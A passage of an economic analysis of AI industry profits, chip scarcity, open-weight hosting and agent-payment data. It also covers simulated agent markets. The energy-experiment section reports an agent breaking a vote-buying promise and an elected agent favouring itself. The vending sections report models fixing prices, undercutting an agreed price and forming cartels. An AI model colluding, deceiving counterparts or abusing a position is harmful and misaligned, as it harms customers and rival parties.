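The cloud provider's 14 cents is the least certain number because it is based on Amazon's margin, which includes ordinary web hosting. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out Nvidia chips for AI, had an operating margin of 4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and lost money after paying interest. If CoreWeave replaced Amazon in the chain, the cloud provider would keep less than 2 cents and the chip designer up to 15. A company that buys scarce chips at the full market price and rents them out earns little from the scarcity, because the seller has already charged for it.

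Some companies earn money in several parts of the market. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. These three companies also rent computers to Anthropic, own shares in it and sell competing models. Google designs its own AI chips with help from the chip company Broadcom, so it avoids paying Nvidia's margin on them.

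Anthropic's small loss is also much better than the result of its main rival, OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. Together, the two leading developers lost about 62 cents for every dollar of revenue.

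### Why prices can fall while margins rise

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

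Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of math problems but only 3.2 a year on a harder set.

Falling prices alone don't establish that the price war predicted by the theory of free copying is happening, because costs may have fallen too. Suppose a task sells for $6 and costs $4 to run, a margin of 33 percent. A new model then does the same task at a price of 90 cents. The margin rises to 56 percent if the new model costs 40 cents to run, but falls to 6 percent if it costs 85 cents.

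Anthropic's margins rose while prices were collapsing. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. According to Kahn's figures, revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled. These figures imply that gross margin rose from between 10 and 15 percent in early 2025 to 85 percent in early 2026.

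These facts are compatible because the price indexes track a fixed level of ability, while most customers move on to more capable models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Last year's abilities become nearly worthless, as the subsistence view predicts, but the newest ones sell for several times their running cost. To keep earning that margin, the developer has to keep paying for new models.

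### Many hosts for the same model

Some developers publish their trained models, known as open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can host one and sell access to it. These hosts are the closest thing in today's economy to operators running identical copies.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best closed models on public sale by about three months, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. In the earlier training example, the developer needed nearly five months without a rival to recover its costs, so a three-month lead would have left it with a loss unless some customers stayed after the rival arrived.

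Many customers evidently stay with more expensive models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied sales through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Closed models had most of the usage, even though open-weight models of similar measured ability cost about 90 percent less.

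Paying more for a closed model can be rational. Suppose a programmer's time is worth $80 an hour, and an hour of help costs $2 from a closed model and 20 cents from an open one. If the closed model saves two more minutes of the programmer's time, that is worth $2.67, more than the extra $1.80. A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price as long as the model is cheap compared with the work it helps with. An operator that replaces the programmer altogether can't justify the higher price this way, because the model is then most of its cost.

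Hosts' own earnings are harder to find out. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published one day's figures for its own service, which ran the same models it had released to everyone. At $2 an hour per chip, the computers cost $87,072 for the day. Had every customer paid the list price of its best model, R1, revenue would have been $562,027, for a margin of 85 percent. DeepSeek added that its true revenue was much lower because it gave some of the service away, charged less for another model and offered discounts at night.

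If rivals could have run R1 as cheaply as DeepSeek did, free entry should have cut the list price by up to 85 percent. One likely obstacle was that rivals could download the model but had too few customers. A host saves money by processing many customers' requests on the same chips at once. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and can process 1,000 requests an hour. A host that fills the chip pays 0.2 cents per request, while one with only 200 requests an hour pays 1 cent. Once a host keeps its chips full, growing further doesn't reduce this cost, so several large hosts can compete, but small ones struggle.

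For the same reason, a low price for an open model is weak evidence of subsistence earnings. The host may be selling below cost to attract traffic, or well above cost because it keeps its chips busier than anyone else does. Its accounts could show which, but large hosts usually sell many other things and don't report model hosting separately.

### How firmly do developers hold their customers?

Kahn reports that most of Anthropic's business customers pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June 2026, contracts guaranteed the company about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than its sales in the second quarter. It has started offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years.

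So far, few of Anthropic's customers seem to be leaving. A typical group of customers from a year earlier now spends about nine times as much, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But this average could hide many departures, because a few customers whose spending grew enormously would make up for them. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

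Customers can also move work to a rival without closing their account. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models, and no model led in every kind of work. Revenue rankings have changed quickly too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at $13 billion a year in August 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion and OpenAI's just over $40 billion. Both grew very fast, so Anthropic overtook OpenAI mostly by winning new spending. It is unclear how either would fare if the market stopped growing.

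Competitors also learn from the leader. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If they are right, competitors are buying answers that let them catch up with Anthropic, and paying much less for them than Anthropic spends on research.

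### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, but the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss. The table combines the computing bill from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) with figures from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and from Rijo and Lorica.

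| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | about $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | 48¢ | about 59¢ |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Margin before stock-based pay and donations | 19% | 15% |

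Part of the loss came from a non-cash charge of $2 billion that Anthropic recorded for matching its employees' donations to charity, which is unrelated to the market. Without this charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The last row of the table excludes the charge and still shows a decline, so the decline had another cause as well.

Anthropic attributes its loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that demand was higher than it expected. Anthropic has not published the difference in price. If the short-term contracts cost 13 percent more than long-term ones, paying the long-term price would have saved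 about $575 million, enough to cancel the loss. If they cost 50 percent more, it would have saved $1.7 billion.

This is the scarce-chip example in practice, and the chip owner who collects the extra money can even be a competitor of the company renting the chips. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, expects Anthropic to pay it up to $3.1 billion a month for computing. Either company can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice.

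Competition also lowered Anthropic's margin. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. If it had sold the same amount of work without them, its margin in the last row would have been about 18 percent instead of 15. That difference probably overstates the effect of competition, since customers would have bought less at higher prices, and some of the cuts may have passed on lower running costs. But it suggests that price pressure mattered more than the company's explanation implies.

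Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly caught in a price war with Chinese developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts more weight on quality, arguing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that growth slowed because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models that summer while OpenAI's new one impressed them. He adds that demand may also be seasonally weak in those months.

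Finally, the loss was partly a choice. A 6 percent cut in the computing bill would have erased it, and nearly three quarters of that bill in the first half of the year did not go to serving customers. A company that trained no new models could report a huge profit for a few months, until its customers moved to a competitor's newer model. This spending is an investment in growth, but a developer whose products are outdated in six months also needs it to compete. Sutton's theory of escalating fixed costs fits this situation well.

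The evidence therefore suggests that a shortage of chips was the immediate cause of the loss, and that Anthropic needs so many chips because it competes with rivals on quality. Price competition also contributed, but prices were still far above running costs.

### Will the chip rents last?

Rent on chips should shrink as factories catch up with demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). But Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Because chips are getting cheaper for the work they do, the computing these companies buy has grown even faster than their spending, so the gap is wider than these figures show. As long as it persists, chip owners and designers can keep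 charging scarcity prices.

Suppliers charge less for long contracts, perhaps because they expect the shortage to ease. They may also accept the lower price simply because a long contract protects them if demand collapses.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Part of the money is for its own data centers, which it hopes will replace the short-term contracts with cheaper capacity. If chips stay scarce, the commitments will let Anthropic keep rent that it now pays to others, like the agent in the earlier example that signed its chip lease before the shortage. If chips become plentiful, Anthropic will have to pay more than rivals that rent at the market price.

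Its ability to make such commitments is an advantage over newcomers. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes the company's expansion as a sign that money is unlikely to be the first thing to limit the leading developers. A company without that record would find it much harder to persuade a chip supplier to reserve capacity.

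### Reading the accounts of a growing industry

Fast growth in training spending makes developers look less profitable than their models are. Suppose every model earns twice its training cost in the year after training, and each costs four times as much to train as the one before. A developer that spends $1 billion on its first model earns $2 billion from it the next year, but spends $4 billion on the second, so it reports a loss of $2 billion. A year later it earns $8 billion, spends $16 billion on the third and reports a loss of $8 billion, although the first two models each earned twice what they cost. If it had kept training spending at $4 billion that year, it would have reported a profit of $4 billion.

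These accounts would look the same if the latest model were about to fail. The $16 billion is already spent, and only next year's sales will show whether it was a good investment. OpenAI's losses therefore don't establish whether the company is building a very valuable position or will never recover its costs.

Growth also reduces competition. Customers' combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in eight months in 2026, and when spending grows that fast, every seller can expand without taking customers from another. The chip shortage limits price wars too, as in the earlier example with two developers. A settled market would have slower growth and probably enough chips, so margins on serving customers could be much lower than 85 percent. They could also stay high if weaker developers gave up on training and left only one or two sellers.

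The record is too short to estimate how long high profits last. Anthropic has published only seven quarters of figures, and its revenue in the last of them was about twelve times that of a year earlier. The data do show that OpenAI was overtaken within a year despite a large early lead in revenue, and that the leader's prices stayed above running cost even though a rival three months behind charged a tenth as much.

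## How AI agents have fared in simulated and real markets

An agent that finishes a year with no money may have lost its profit to competitors, or it may have run its business badly. Suppose again that an hour of bookkeeping sells for $6 and costs $1 to run. The agent has nothing left if rivals push the price down to $1, or if the price stays at $6 but the agent pays out $5 an hour in refunds for its mistakes. A better model would fix the mistakes, but it would not bring the price back up.

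A Bitcoin miner or an arbitrage program does one narrow task reliably, so when it earns little, competition is the likely reason. General-purpose agents still make many mistakes, so it is harder to tell whether competition explains their low earnings.

### Bidding for work in AI-Work

AI-Work, the simulated market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, resembles a website for freelancers. In each round, agents see a list of jobs, each with a type of task and a budget. They also see who won recent jobs and how much every agent has earned, but not what the others bid. Each agent then either bids or trains. An agent that trains earns nothing that round, but its skill at one type of task moves a tenth of the way toward the maximum of 1, so a skill of 0.50 rises to 0.55.

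A formula stands in for the clients. It scores each bid, with a little random variation, as

reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for 90 percent of the budget gets the same score as a rival with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 58 percent. The platform matches jobs to agents using these scores and the agents' own preferences, and it limits how many jobs one agent can take. The quality of the work then raises or lowers the agent's reputation. In the main experiments, the simulation drew the quality of the work from each agent's skill instead of having the agents do the jobs, so it tested only their business decisions.

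Eight language models, all from 2025, competed for 100 rounds against two simple programs with fixed rules. The table shows four of the models and one of the programs.

| Agent | Market share | Average winning bid, as a share of budget | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | $703 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | $587 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | $212 |
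| Program that always bids 90% of the budget | 7.1% | 91% | $375 |

GPT-OSS-120B came first by charging much less than the others. If its jobs had about the same budgets as GPT-5's, it did roughly 39 percent more work for 3 percent more money. The simulation charges nothing for computing, but if each job had cost more than about 7 percent of its budget to run, GPT-5 would have made the larger profit.

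In some runs, the experimenters also let agents see the winning prices from the previous round. Late in these runs, winning bids averaged 61 percent of the job's budget, compared with 71 percent when prices stayed secret. Prices fell under every version of the scoring and reputation rules. Agents also trained less on average, though this effect varied more with the rules. An agent that knows the last winning price can undercut it immediately, while training helps only after several rounds.

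Since the same agents took part under both rules, this is good evidence that they compete on price when they can see the price they have to beat. The experiment couldn't test whether prices would fall to running costs, because the agents had none and no new agents could enter. Clients also cared more about reputation than price, so well-regarded agents could charge more. When the experimenters raised the weight clients gave to price from 0.1 to 0.9, one group of agents cut its bids from 93 to 62 percent of the budget.

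In markets where every agent ran on GPT-5, agents prompted to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead won about 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. Rivals could easily copy this advantage, since they would need only the text of the prompt. If every agent used the prompt, none could gain share from it.

Agents had more trouble displacing established competitors. Thirty rounds into one experiment, a type of task that had paid little began to pay well. Agents with the better prompt shifted 12.5 percentage points of their bidding toward it, but returned to their old specialty when the agents already doing those tasks outcompeted them.

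### When one agent can take many jobs

In AI-Work, when agents could take more jobs at once, those with the best reputations got a disproportionate share of the work. When there was only one type of task, a single agent could take over the market.

More variety in the types of job reduced this inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one participant has everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. Among 100 agents, the coefficient would be 0.70 if 30 split all the work equally and the rest got none, and 0.24 if 76 split it equally. Variety helps because an agent has a separate reputation for each type of job, so the leader in one type does not automatically lead in the others.

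The 100 agents in this test chose their actions at random, unlike the language models in the bidding experiments. The result shows that the market's rules can concentrate work even when agents have no strategy. Language models might spread out further by looking for neglected specialties, or they might all crowd into the best-paid one.

The clients in AI-Work follow a formula, but agents may also do the buying. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The buying agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Sellers in such a market would have more reason to spend on speed, as high-frequency traders do, than to cut prices. But this bias is a flaw in the buying agents, and a customer whose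 agent waited for several offers would get better deals.

### Agents that run out of energy

In AI-Work, an agent that earns nothing keeps running. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, simulated agents that dropped out when they ran out of energy. Each simulated world had six identical agents, based on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an agent earned the units only if a program confirmed its answer.

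The twelve main worlds had 72 agents. Their combined energy account, at the stated rates, looks like this:

| | Units of energy |
|---|---|
| Starting balances | 2,736 |
| Earned from 62 solved puzzles | 944 |
| Daily charges, over 791 days of agents' lives | −2,373 |
| 18,349 calls to the model | −1,468 |

The agents were charged 161 units more than their income and starting balances combined, which was possible because an agent could owe more on its last day than it had. Even if every agent had left almost a full day's charge unpaid, the 72 agents together could have held only about 55 units at the end. Some agents were richer than others along the way, but none accumulated lasting wealth.

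This happened because the agents solved too few puzzles. Competition cannot explain it, because the rewards were fixed and no agent could win work by accepting less. Six agents making the average number of calls used about 29 units a day, while the three daily puzzles were worth 70. Since the 62 solved puzzles earned only 944 units, at least 54 of them were the easiest kind. The agents spent more on model calls than they earned from all their work. They lasted 11 days on average, while an agent that did nothing would have lasted 12.

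The agents did trade with one another, making 86 transfers worth about 135 units in total. In 30 cases, the recipient could not otherwise have paid its next daily charge. Some transfers were loans. Agents made no transfers in two of the twelve worlds or in a separate test world that had no puzzles to solve.

Differences in wealth came partly from control over who could work. The agents held elections in all the main worlds. In half of them, the elected agent handed out the puzzles, while in the other half the system assigned them at random. Inequality was higher where the elected agent handed out the puzzles, and that agent tended to give itself more of the work. In one election, an agent promised a rival a puzzle in return for its vote, won, and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking the promise.

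Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which energy was displayed but running out had no effect. Agents made only one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. They still fought over the puzzles and made 36 promises of access to them. A scarce position can therefore give one of several identical agents an advantage, but the advantage was worth little here because the whole group was running at a loss.

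### Vending machines on the same street

Stronger models can run a simple business at a profit, at least in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent must order stock, set prices, pay daily fees and deal with suppliers who may try to cheat it. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run rival machines.

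Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same busy street in San Francisco. The models could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

The models started to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. They were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

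The incentive is the same as in the earlier price war between two developers. If three sellers split sales of 300 bottles a day equally and customers always bought from the cheapest machine, the one-cent cut would raise Sol's daily profit from $65 to $192 until the others responded.

Other tests produced more durable cooperation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A seller that succeeded could keep high profits without being any better at running a vending machine.

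These tests are evidence that current agents both undercut and collude without being told to do either. They are much weaker evidence about markets with free entry. An agreement among three sellers is easier to maintain than one among 9,000, and in the Arena nobody can open a fourth machine when prices are high. The competitors are also different models, so the one with the highest balance may have won through skill that would give it no advantage over its own copies.

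### A shop with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's offices, in a trial called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and manage stock, but that the first phase was not profitable. The agent's mistakes added up, and customers talked it into discounts.

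Anthropic gave examples of the agent's mistakes in its own account in June 2025. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. At one point it charged $3 for a can of cola next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free. The agent couldn't compete with free cola on price, but failing to respond was still a mistake because it could have stocked something else.

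The second phase went better, but the experimenters had switched to a newer model, rewritten the instructions, and added tools and new roles at the same time, so IntuitionLabs cautions that nobody can tell which change helped. The improvement is what one would expect if incompetence caused the early losses. But the experiment took place in a company office with only one shop and friendly customers, so it provides little evidence about how competition would affect a competent agent's profits.

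### Paying by the request

Shops and simulations involve a handful of agents, but a payment system called x402 has records of hundreds of millions of small payments. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced it in May 2025 so that software could buy things on its own. When a program requests a paid service, the website sends a price, and the program signs a payment, usually in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. A company called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee, and the program gets the service.

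*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped create, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. The largest category of purchases is the use of AI models, where one answer might cost 2 cents, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

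Some of these agents pay for their own computing, but not out of their own earnings. Grigera Naón explains that a developer puts money into the agent's wallet, much like an allowance. In one part of the study, about 90 percent of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days.

Most of the money in x402 payments may not involve agents, because any script can make one and the record looks the same as an agent's. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a report from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, examined $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains. Hodge removed payments that addresses made to themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of likely commerce.

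Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The loose test counts any payer whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. By that test, agents account for 7.5 percent of the likely commerce, or $1.9 million. The strict test also requires activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller, which lowers the share to 0.6 percent, or about $154,000. That is just under $10,000 a month over 16 months, in line with his estimate that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Both tests miss agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price, so the true figure could be higher.

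In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for payments on Base over 280 days that returned to the payer, directly or through a closed group of wallets. These made up 21 percent of payments and 54 percent of the total value. Another 64 percent of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets, which could belong to someone faking activity or to a legitimate company that manages wallets for many customers.

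Faking activity is cheap. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment, and the facilitators would pay those fees.

Other counts differ widely, mainly because analysts include different things:

| Source | Period | All payments counted | What remains after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million from likely agents |
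| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 2026, Base | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to identifiable services, at most $20.3 million to independent parties |

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the adjusted total of x402 payments since May 2025 at about $15.0 million. The data company Bitquery counted $2.6 billion of x402-type payments in August 2026, but almost nine tenths of that came from one contract that moves money between blockchains. Bitquery attributes only about $57,000 to agents on Base and Polygon. Without that contract's transfers, these amounts are tiny next to the $17 billion that Anthropic took in over three months, so x402 covers a very small part of the work that agents do. Most customers pay for agents by ordinary invoice or subscription.

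### What the sellers take in

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total. There were 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, so the average seller took in $7.58. Buyers and sellers are counted by address, and one company may control thousands of addresses.

In Coinbase's catalog of services, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings on Base that paid into only 811 addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had received a payment, and half of the 624 had earned less than $4 in total. Only 249 had earned $10 or more. Two websites that generate listings from templates produced more than three quarters of the catalog and had earned about $2,234 between them.

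By December 2026 the market had many more sellers but not much more money. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* lists 96,056 services with measured use. In 30 days they handled 3.15 million calls, worth $74,931 at list price, or an average of 78 cents per service. The index calculates the dollar total by multiplying the calls providers report by their advertised prices. Nobody checks that customers paid, so the total is not a measure of revenue.

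The average is also misleading because the value is spread very unevenly. One service accounts for 49 percent of it and the top three for 75 percent, which leaves an average of about 19 cents for each of the others. This concentration is weak evidence that a few sellers have pulled ahead, because the leading service charges 2 cents a call and a single script calling it all day could produce most of its total.

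Revenue of 19 cents a month doesn't amount to subsistence, because a seller with hardly any customers may charge ten times its running cost and still take in almost nothing. It can stay listed because a listing costs next to nothing. The index gained 29,553 listings in the six days to December 2, which suggests that almost anyone can offer a service, though many of the new listings may be near-duplicates. The index has no data on costs, and it doesn't separate services that agents run from ordinary software that agents can buy.

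### How to detect profits lost to competition

To measure the effect of competition, an experiment has to change the number of rivals while keeping the agent's ability the same. Suppose a perfect seller with no rivals could make $1,000 a month, and an agent running the same shop makes $600, losing $400 to mistakes. The experimenters then open four more shops run by copies of the agent, without adding customers, and the agent's profit falls to $50. If a perfect seller could have made only $80 against those four rivals, mistakes now cost the agent $30, and competition has reduced the achievable profit by $920.

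Vending-Bench could come close to this, because it already has versions with and without rivals. Andon Labs would need to run the same model in both, with the same customers, and let identical copies open new machines as long as they made money. If the theory of free copying is right, the average machine's balance should then fall toward zero. If the first machine was still profitable after dozens of copies had arrived, it would have a lasting advantage, and the experimenters could look for the source in supplier contracts, a good location or a cartel.

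AI-Work's comparison of secret and visible prices isolates one effect of competition, because the agents had the same abilities under both rules. The experiment could also test the subsistence view if agents paid for each call to their model and could enter or leave the market. If that view is right, the winning bid for a $10 job would settle near $1 when the job cost $1 to run, and near $2 when it cost $2. A price that stayed at $6 in both cases would be evidence against it.

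The energy experiment would instead need to let agents compete by accepting a smaller reward. This would work only with models that can solve the puzzles, because agents that already lose energy at the full reward have no surplus to compete away. Zhang and Shang mention OpenLife, a system that gives long-running agents budgets, payments and income from outside. If its agents paid their computing bills from that income, and their owners neither topped up the accounts nor withdrew the profits, the agents' savings would be direct evidence on whether agents accumulate capital.

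Researchers cannot assign rivals at random in markets with real payments, but they can observe what happens when a new seller arrives. The best test would involve several x402 sellers offering the same open-weight model, so that buyers get the same answers from each. Researchers would have to exclude payments that sellers make to themselves and estimate what each seller spends on chips. If prices fell toward that cost after each arrival, while the sellers' error rates and costs stayed the same, incompetence could not explain the lost profit.
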